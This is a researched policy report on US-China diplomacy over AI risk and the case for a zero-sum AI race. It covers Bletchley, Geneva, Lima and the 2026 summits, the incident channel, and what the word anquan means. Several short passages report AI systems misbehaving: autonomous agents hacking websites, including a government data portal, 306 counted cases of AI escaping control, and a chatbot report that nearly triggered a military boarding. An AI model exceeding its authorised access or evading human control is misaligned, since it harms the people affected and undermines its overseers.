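# US-China cooperation on AI security, and what a zero-sum race would cost

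## What the dispute is about

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments expect AI to bring wealth and military strength, and neither wants the other to pull ahead. Officials, researchers and company heads also warn of dangers that would cross borders, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or AI that its owners can no longer control. The dispute is over whether the two countries should treat AI as a race that one of them must win, a danger that they must manage together, or both.

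The United States and China are hostile over AI, but they are still talking. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and Beijing has accused Washington of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press story *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026). President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and they met again in Shenzhen that November. Before the September meeting, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be close to impossible. She thought the two leaders did not need one, because acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries would be enough to give their officials room to work.

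### The two AI sectors

Much of the contest concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and compute, the chips and machine time needed to train and run AI models. American companies lead in both, though analysts dispute by how much. Private investors fund most of the American effort. US export controls, which ban or require licenses for foreign sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them, keep the best chips from Chinese buyers. Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them through the company's service but cannot download them or look inside. Chinese companies more often release open models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, and they charge less. The Chinese state pushes AI into factories and everyday services.

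JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American and Chinese strategies as different theories of how a country wins. The United States is betting that having the most capable models will give it a strategic advantage that nobody can challenge, while China is betting that wide adoption, and AI built into physical industry, will matter more in the end.

The evidence for the Chinese half of that contrast is weaker than people often assume. In *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Richard Gray and Michael Gary of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared surveys of AI use and found that they contradict each other. A July 2024 survey found that 83 percent of Chinese organizations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that about 15 percent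 of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 percent in the United States. China's lead in factory robots is much clearer, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States.

The two sectors also depend on each other more than talk of a race suggests. Airbnb, an American company, uses a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba for customer service, and CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges.

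### Safety, security and *anquan*

Specialists who write in English usually distinguish AI safety from AI security. AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems that malfunction, act against instructions or escape human control. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had such a failure when its autonomous agents (AI programs that carry out online tasks on their own) hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. AI security means protecting people and states from AI misuse and attack, and protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. Someone who uses a model to help build a bioweapon creates a security problem, because the malice comes from the user and the model may be working as designed. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists both kinds of danger among the risks that concern both countries.

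Engineers draw the line a little differently, by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns what a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns what hostile surroundings may do to the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets past a self-driving car's check on software updates and installs one that changes how the car perceives the road. The break-in is a security failure and the crash that may follow is a safety failure, so a reviewer who looks only for faults in the car could miss the cause. On this stricter reading, the bioweapon case falls partly under both, because the harm runs outward from the system but a hostile person directs it. Governments tend to treat it as a security matter anyway.

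The two problems also call for different methods. Safety engineers can often use past data to estimate how likely an accident is, then work to make it less likely. That approach fails against an attacker. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fault that chance would trigger once in a million times may occur every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case.

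The difference between safety and security matters for diplomacy because safety knowledge is usually easier to share. Qi and colleagues recall that when American officials considered helping other countries look after nuclear weapons, they often found it more feasible to share safety techniques, since security details could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. The same is probably true of AI. A laboratory can explain how it tests whether a model obeys a shutdown command without revealing much, but explaining how it protects the model from theft would help thieves.

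"AI safety" and "AI security" are harder to distinguish in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which makes the two terms identical. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese engineers are aware of the difference, but the shared word gives them no easy way to mark it in a title, a standard or a review form, so they have to work it out from context each time. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, which suggests guarding and protection, for security.

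Official texts blur the line between "safety" and "security". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of a draft Chinese standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The draft's own English title used "security", but the translator chose "safety" in most places and had to add a note about the wording. CSET's translation of the finished standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has "safety" in its title and an introduction that gives the aim as improving "safety and security".

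*Anquan* can also cover much more than either English word. Another Chinese standard for generative AI, also translated by CSET, lists more than 30 specific risks, including widely recognized ones such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data. It also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about Chinese history and China's political system. An American who reads "AI safety" in a Chinese document may imagine an out-of-control machine when the text is mostly about what a chatbot is allowed to say.

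Analysts disagree about how much common ground lies behind the word *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has argued that the word, which has a loose meaning in Chinese policy documents, has begun to cover international concerns, including the fear that AI could threaten human existence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, went further and wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about such readings. Its example of an "imagined convergence" is an AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 and issued in Chinese and English. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, hypothesizes that *anquan* joins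 technical safety to national security and is closely associated with the Chinese words for stability and society. This hypothesis fits the standards described above.

English reports on the Shenzhen meeting used both "safety" and "security" for what Xi wanted. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) used "safety". In the English account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and to keep AI under human control. In English, human control is usually considered a safety aim, so Xinhua was probably using "security" to translate *anquan* in its wide sense, which includes safety. For this reason, "AI security" in US-China talks often includes AI safety.

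English usage is not stable either. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a stronger emphasis on national security and criminal misuse. Qi and colleagues worry that the United States might propose an agreement on "AI safety", meaning to include security, and surprise a partner who expected the narrower subject familiar from nuclear talks. A vague word can sometimes help two governments sign an agreement, since each can read it in its own way, but the agreement then holds only until an incident forces them to decide what it covers.

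### What zero-sum means

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. When two people play poker for money, for example, the winner's gain equals the loser's loss. No agreement about the stakes can help both players, because any change that leaves one richer leaves the other poorer.

Fierce competition does not by itself make a contest zero-sum. Two fishing fleets on one lake may compete just as hard as rivals in a zero-sum contest, since neither can catch a fish the other has taken. But the total catch can change. If both fleets take all they can, the stock collapses and both lose. A catch limit could leave both better off while they still compete for their shares.

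Parts of the AI contest are zero-sum. Only one country can be first to a given capability, and a military edge is worth having because the other side lacks it. In other parts, the two countries can gain or lose together. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without anyone ordering them to. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Such a crisis could hurt both countries, so both would benefit from a way to prevent it.

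Beliefs about the contest matter too, because two governments that wrongly think it is zero-sum will turn down limits that would benefit both. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, from Trump's first term, warned that when each side sees the other's every advance as a setback, both have less reason to coordinate on shared problems or to learn from each other.

### Prize, spending and loss

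Claims that the race could waste trillions of dollars often run together three different sums.

The United States and China are competing for the economic gains expected from AI. A well-known forecast by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Brookings, put these gains at $15.7 trillion worldwide by 2030, with 70 percent, or about $11 trillion, going to the two countries. The forecast predates ChatGPT, so it is now useful mainly as an illustration. Gains that large are a reason to compete, and rivalry wastes them only to the extent that it shrinks or delays them.

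Spending is the money that companies and governments put into pursuing the prize, such as the estimated $490 billion that JPMorganChase reports American firms spent on AI in 2025. That money is not necessarily lost, because a data center can keep earning after its owner has paid for it. Much of the American spending would probably go ahead even if China had no AI industry, because American companies also compete with one another. However, JPMorganChase notes that the productivity gains needed to justify the investment have not yet appeared in the wider economy, and that fears of a bubble persist. A bubble would waste money whether or not rivalry with China had caused it.

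The cost of the race is only the harm that the rivalry itself causes. Measuring it requires estimating what would have happened without the rivalry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American firms spend $100 billion on data centers in a year, that they would have spent $80 billion without Chinese competition, and that the extra $20 billion earns back only $15 billion. The rivalry has then cost them $5 billion.

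The loss from the rivalry can also be larger than anything in the spending figures. It includes accidents that happen because a company rushed its tests, and profitable trade that the two countries give up. Gains from competition, such as cheaper models, reduce the total. Nobody can observe the world without the rivalry, so any estimate of the loss depends heavily on what its author assumes about that world.

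### Three positions

Some people want the United States to win the AI race. They believe the leading country will gain a lasting advantage, and that slowing down would hand that advantage to China. Others reject the race because they believe the rivalry leaves both countries poorer and in more danger, whoever is ahead. A third group believes the two countries can and should keep competing for markets and power while working together on the dangers that threaten both.

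The positions do not divide neatly by country. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something close to the mixed position in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to keep competing but wanted them to guard against shared risks. China's foreign ministry sounds opposed to the race when it says that "vicious competition" serves no one's interest, but Beijing has planned since 2017 to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

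Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn criticism for seeking both cooperation with China and restrictions on it. In a September 2026 essay, he called for slower AI development, which he said would require cooperation with China, and asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. ABC News reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposals a "Cold War playbook".

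## What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a communication line for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds. Even this short list should be read with care, because the two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings and the accounts differ. Some of the promises have no visible result yet.

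### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together on understanding the risks, but the declaration did not oblige any of them to do anything specific.

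President Joe Biden and Xi met two weeks later at Woodside, California. They affirmed that their governments' experts needed to meet about the dangers of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Chinese side included officials from the state planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

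The two governments described the Geneva meeting in similar tones but differed on what it covered. The White House said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. China's foreign ministry, quoted by Zhang (2024) in China Daily, listed technological risks, "global governance, and other issues of concern". China also called Geneva the first meeting of an "intergovernmental dialogue", implying that more would follow.

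The talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the makeup of the delegations, whose political and technical members lacked proper counterparts on the other side. They want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. A diplomat may have the authority to make a promise about model testing but not know whether anyone can keep it, while an engineer may know what is feasible but lack the authority to promise it.

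Biden and Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this principle in its own account of the meeting, with no procedure for checking compliance. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes it as a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, which makes it sound firmer than it was. The commitment is still the clearest restriction on the use of AI that both governments have confirmed.

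### The restart in Beijing

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Werbach notes that the administration rolled back American work on AI governance and attacked other countries' efforts to coordinate. But he also saw an opening for cooperation, because the administration kept working on AI failures that could threaten national security.

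The idea of official talks came back before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. A Fudan University preview of the visit cited a May 6 Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering an AI dialogue under Bessent. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was answering a reporter's question, and The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* presents his answer as confirmation of what Bessent had already said.

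Guo's announcement contained no date, agenda or names. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander still called the dialogue "proposed". They advised the two governments to keep it modest, with officials exchanging technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. Under their proposal, the talks would not cover export controls, policy on open models or access to American models.

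### Washington in September

Serious talks began shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The American and Chinese trade teams met in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23. The meetings were officially about trade, but China Daily headlined its report *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

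China's commerce ministry has given the fullest account of who runs the dialogue. It said on September 28 that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade talks, would establish the AI dialogue under the same arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. It also said they had already held the first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead reports a US administration plan for "inaugural" talks in November. The White House's wording favors the Chinese account, since "next exchange" implies an earlier one.

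Trade negotiators are useful for this role because they meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But putting them in charge also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs, and the two countries' trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. Neither government has named the technical experts, if any, who will join He and Bessent, so it is unclear whether the governments have fixed the problem that MacCarthy and Schonander identified in Geneva.

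The White House published its fact sheet on the summit late on September 25, and China published its list of eight points the next day. The table compares the American wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) with the official English version of China's list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

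| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
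| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agree to establish one for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not in the eight points |
| Basis of the relationship | Respect, fairness and reciprocity | Respect, fairness and reciprocity |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
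| Tolls on international waterways | No country or institution may impose them | No country or institution may impose them |
| Tariffs | More favorable treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction | A reciprocal $30 billion tariff reduction |

The American and Chinese clauses on AI match almost word for word, except that one uses "SI" where the other uses "AI", so officials on both sides probably worked from a shared draft. The clauses on Iran differ more. The American one forbids Iran from having a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese one requires Iran to keep a promise it has already made.

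Neither AI clause contains the word "safety" or "security". The Chinese original, reproduced in TMTPost's *中美达成八点成果共识*, also refers to "risks and benefits" and does not use *anquan*, the Chinese word for both. This wording leaves the scope of the talks almost unlimited. A session on "risks" could cover bioweapons, lost jobs or chatbots that offend a government.

The timing is imprecise. "By November", unlike "in November", could mean before the month began. The commerce ministry's wording, "before the end of November", would also allow a meeting in October.

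### "Super intelligence"

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term. Trump objects to the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake.

China has not confirmed that Xi agreed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes its foreign ministry as saying it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording". NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, a Reuters report, gives a warmer version in which the ministry values the American term. But the ministry then spoke of seeking consensus, which suggests the two sides had not reached one. China's own texts still use "artificial intelligence".

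The two names could cause confusion later. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If the term has the researchers' meaning, an agreement on "SI incidents" would cover almost nothing that happens today. The Chinese text and the way American officials talk both suggest the broader meaning.

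The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, warned after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yeni Şafak reported that Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to have a central role.

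The two governments can exchange information without agreeing on why they are doing it. Their disagreement will matter if China proposes making something from the talks an international rule, because the United States has already said it will refuse.

### What the incident channel covers

In September the two governments agreed to establish a channel. On November 10, Bessent still described it as something the two sides "had agreed to establish", and neither government has announced that it is working or that anyone has used it.

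The basic terms are not public either. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Stan points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. The Chinese word in the eight points, *shijian*, can mean any event or incident, so it does not settle the question. The governments have not said which offices would send and receive a warning, or how quickly.

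*中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, describes two unsettled questions: who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and whether one government may set the reporting threshold alone. It says China wants equal terms and does not want Washington to control the definition. This is a commentator's reading, not an official position, but it fits the American proposal for alerts about national security threats, because each government has its own idea of what threatens it.

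The threshold also determines how many warnings the channel carries. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organization, of 306 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems escaped control. Reporting all of them would have meant about ten warnings a day, and a serious one would be easy to miss. A very high threshold would reduce the number of warnings, but it would also let a government leave an embarrassing failure unreported.

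Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent suggested future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both dangers would threaten both governments. Each government would find it harder to report an incident in which its own AI had nearly caused a clash with the other.

Something like that may already have happened. According to a CNN report of September 18, retold by Huxiu, an analyst at the US military's special operations command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the conflict between the United States and Iran. The resulting report wrongly claimed the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. CNN cited four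 sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

Huxiu suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, since the trade teams met two days after CNN's report. The timing is suggestive, but the two governments have never linked the events, and their leaders had already agreed to a dialogue in May. At most, the story might explain why the channel was added to the agenda.

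The cargo ship case is more useful as a test of the terms. To warn China, the United States would have had to admit that its forces almost boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and nothing in the September texts would clearly have required it to give that warning. The case might instead fall under the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two militaries agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported both arrangements, but neither government has explained how they would work together if a military AI system failed.

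### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

The exchange of test methods would go beyond the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. But Bessent was describing what he expected, and neither government has since announced sharing any methods.

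Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, and the two hugged briefly (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, Washington had taken steps to tighten its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

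Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said it had harmful elements that needed careful management. Kratsios had made the same objection more bluntly in September, when he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

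These positions conflict less than they first appear to, because Trump was rejecting worldwide rules while Xi was asking for coordination between two countries. Trump even called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi also wants global rules, and had argued for them in Shanghai in July. A bilateral arrangement is therefore the part of his program that Trump has some reason to accept. The ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

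Bessent made a broader claim about the meeting the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than the Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons.

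Bessent's wording makes it hard to know what the leaders accepted. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target. The other two might apply only to the order that sent the drone. "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of the Lima statement, since it would cover a person who glances at a screen and presses a button.

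No Chinese text in the public accounts described here confirms Bessent's version. Xi's appeal for human control of AI in general would be consistent with a military agreement but does not establish one. The EconoTimes article appeared the day before Bessent spoke, so the lack of a specific mechanism in the ministry's account does not show that China rejects what he said. For now, the only evidence for the military agreement is one American official's account, whereas both governments backed the Lima statement.

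It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" in the White House fact sheet to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange happened, because AI came up when Trump and Xi met. But China's commerce ministry had described a dialogue under He and Bessent that was due to meet again by the end of the month, and a few remarks between presidents would hardly count as a session of that dialogue. The report of Bessent's CNBC interview mentions no separate session.

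The public record is clearer for the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up in the same year to manage tariff cuts. Ng reported that China's commerce ministry had announced that the board held its first meeting by video on November 13 and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon. A similar announcement about the AI dialogue, with a date and the next step, would settle the question.

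Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will probably have to finalize the tariff cuts there and decide what happens to the trade truce. The article mentions no AI agreement planned for Miami.

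## The case for winning the race

Some American officials who talk to China about AI also want to beat it. In June 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead*). People who share his view need not oppose talks, but they think staying ahead matters more.

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

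1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. An early lead may become a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for the world than an American one.
4. If one side holds back, the lead passes to the other.
5. The United States should therefore run fast and deny China the means to catch up.

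Trump summarized the case in a September 2026 post quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His allies do not all accept every premise. They disagree most about the second, and their view of it affects whether they want to sell American chips to China.

### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the fullest official statement of this position. Its signatories were Kratsios, Rubio and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", which it compares to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain economic and military benefits.

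Part of the plan is to spread American technology. The Commerce Department would put together export packages of chips, models, software and standards for any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The administration feared that allies who could not buy American systems would come to depend on Chinese ones.

The other part is about denying rivals access to chips and chipmaking technology. The administration wanted to use location features on advanced chips to check that they weren't in "countries of concern". It also wanted to control more chipmaking components, because existing rules covered the major systems but missed many of their parts. Allies would have to adopt similar controls or risk tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington restrict some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

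The passages on chips refer to "adversaries" without naming China, but other passages name it. Under those passages, American diplomats were to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and a government testing center was to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

The plan also covers safety, including research on controlling AI and tests for whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The administration saw the American lead as useful for this, since dangers found in American models would probably give early warning of what foreign rivals would have later. This is one of the better arguments for being ahead, and it does not depend on dominating other countries.

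When Trump launched the plan, he promised to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, Fox News reported. Democrats were also concerned about China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Axios reporters found in January 2025 that conversations with Biden's senior officials about AI kept returning to China. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the Trump administration was not exaggerating the race or its importance.

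### AI and national power

The first premise rests on how widely countries can use AI. Nuclear weapons and precision-guided bombs gave a few states an advantage for a time, but each had a narrow purpose. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that AI is different because it can be used in finance, factories, logistics, health care and intelligence work all at once. A country that is better at AI could then be better at almost everything else that makes it strong.

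Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts that models matter this much. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive while manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances "fade into the background". Supporters can reply that AI will improve most of these. That is plausible, but then putting AI to work matters more than having the best model. A country with the second-best model and far more factory robots, as China has, might gain more from AI than the country that invented it.

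### How a lead could become decisive

Being first might still matter if it gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT appeared. They were that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, would come soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance.

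The usual explanation for how a small lead becomes a large one is that AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American laboratory is six months ahead of its Chinese rival when its AI learns to do the research, which then goes ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the American laboratory has done five years of research at the old pace. It is still six months ahead in time, but its lead in capabilities is far larger.

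The leader would then have to use those six months to try to make its lead permanent. It might design weapons that its rival could not counter, or break into the rival's computers and hold back its AI work.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read version of this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought "the free world's very survival" depended on the outcome. The same year, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face an alliance with much stronger armed forces.

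Every step of the argument can fail. Research may not speed up tenfold, because experiments still need chips and time. New weapons need factories and testing. China would keep its nuclear arsenal, so the United States would have to disable nearly all of it or accept the risk of retaliation. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, which is the weakest point in the argument. Supporters can answer that the loser might never get a second chance, so even a modest probability of that outcome deserves a large response.

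It is also doubtful that China is running the same race. Transformer notes that AI+, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute. Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to "[wake] up to AGI" eventually. If he is right, China's present priorities are little reassurance about the future, though American talk of a decisive victory might help cause the change he feared.

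Not everyone who believes in a decisive advantage concludes that the United States should move fast. Amodei wants the democracies to have the largest possible lead so that they have "breathing room" to go slowly, and he would use some of that lead for safety. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America should dominate through faster construction, adoption and deregulation, but also that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and might need a treaty.

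### A long contest for markets

Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that the race has one decisive finish. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. Sacks has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning the chips, software and models that other products depend on. Under that definition, the race resembles competition between computer operating systems. The winner is the company or country whose technology everyone else builds on, and it has to keep winning customers.

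If winning means that American companies sell more AI than Chinese companies every year, the race doesn't need a finish line. This version of the case avoids an objection that Scott raises in *Beyond the Space Race* to the Action Plan's comparison of AI with the space race. The space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, while AI development has no agreed endpoint and a first mover's advantage may be brief. Those differences are a serious problem for anyone who expects a finish line.

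The two versions lead to different policies on chips. If AGI will settle the race within a few years, selling advanced chips to China is reckless. If the race is for market share, refusing to sell them may be a mistake, because Chinese firms will design their own and sell those too. Sacks has argued that it is better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to push China into building replacements.

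The second view gained ground after Trump took office. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington research institute, describes a shift from Biden's emphasis on restricting chips to actively promoting American technology abroad. But the Action Plan kept both aims. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan*, pointed out that the administration had reversed a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that would power Chinese models. Denying China the means to catch up is therefore a less settled part of the position than it sounds.

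### A Chinese lead and an American one

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, argues that the winner's values will "suffuse AI". He expects that if the world adopts Chinese systems, surveillance, propaganda and social control will come with them (Townhall, *Ted Cruz*, 2026). He gives no evidence that a technical lead would have that effect. The effects on surveillance, censorship and military power need to be assessed separately, because a Chinese lead would affect each differently.

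China's leaders allow no opposition parties or independent courts, so little would stop them from using AI to watch their own citizens. An American lead would not stop them either, because Chinese police can use Chinese models even if those aren't the best in the world. The lead matters more in other countries, where governments choose whose systems to buy. The Trump administration's Action Plan claims that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, but gives no examples.

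The evidence on censorship is firmer, because China's standard for generative AI covers how models should answer questions about history and politics. A student in Kenya or Brazil who relies on a Chinese model could receive the Chinese Communist Party's version of events without knowing it. Developers can download an open model and retrain it to remove some of the censorship, but someone using an ordinary app will not.

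American officials also try to influence what AI models say. The Action Plan would require federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and would remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a government guide to AI risks. These powers are much weaker than Chinese censorship, because a company that refuses the terms can still sell to everyone else.

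Cruz joked that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. A Chinese government with a large military lead could coerce its neighbors, above all Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. American voters, judges and journalists can restrain their own government in ways that Chinese citizens cannot. Cruz concedes that technology companies behave badly, but he would rather deal with their excesses than with a communist government's.

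But those restraints protect Americans better than foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. The "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance that Trump called for would alarm any rival, and Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained it. Supporters can reply that dozens of countries have chosen to rely on American military protection, which suggests they fear American power less than the alternatives.

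Beijing disputes the whole comparison. Its foreign ministry answered Amodei's call for democracies to hold a large lead by saying that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. Xi has warned about a "loss of control" of AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, as a government might describe a tool for growth. In Beijing's account, China wants development, and the United States is using talk of danger to protect a monopoly.

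These statements address the charge that China wants to dominate the world, though they cannot prove its intentions, and they leave the charges about surveillance and censorship unanswered. The third premise is therefore strongest on political freedom. It is weaker on accidents, because an AI system that escaped human control would be dangerous whichever country had built it.

### Restraint by one side

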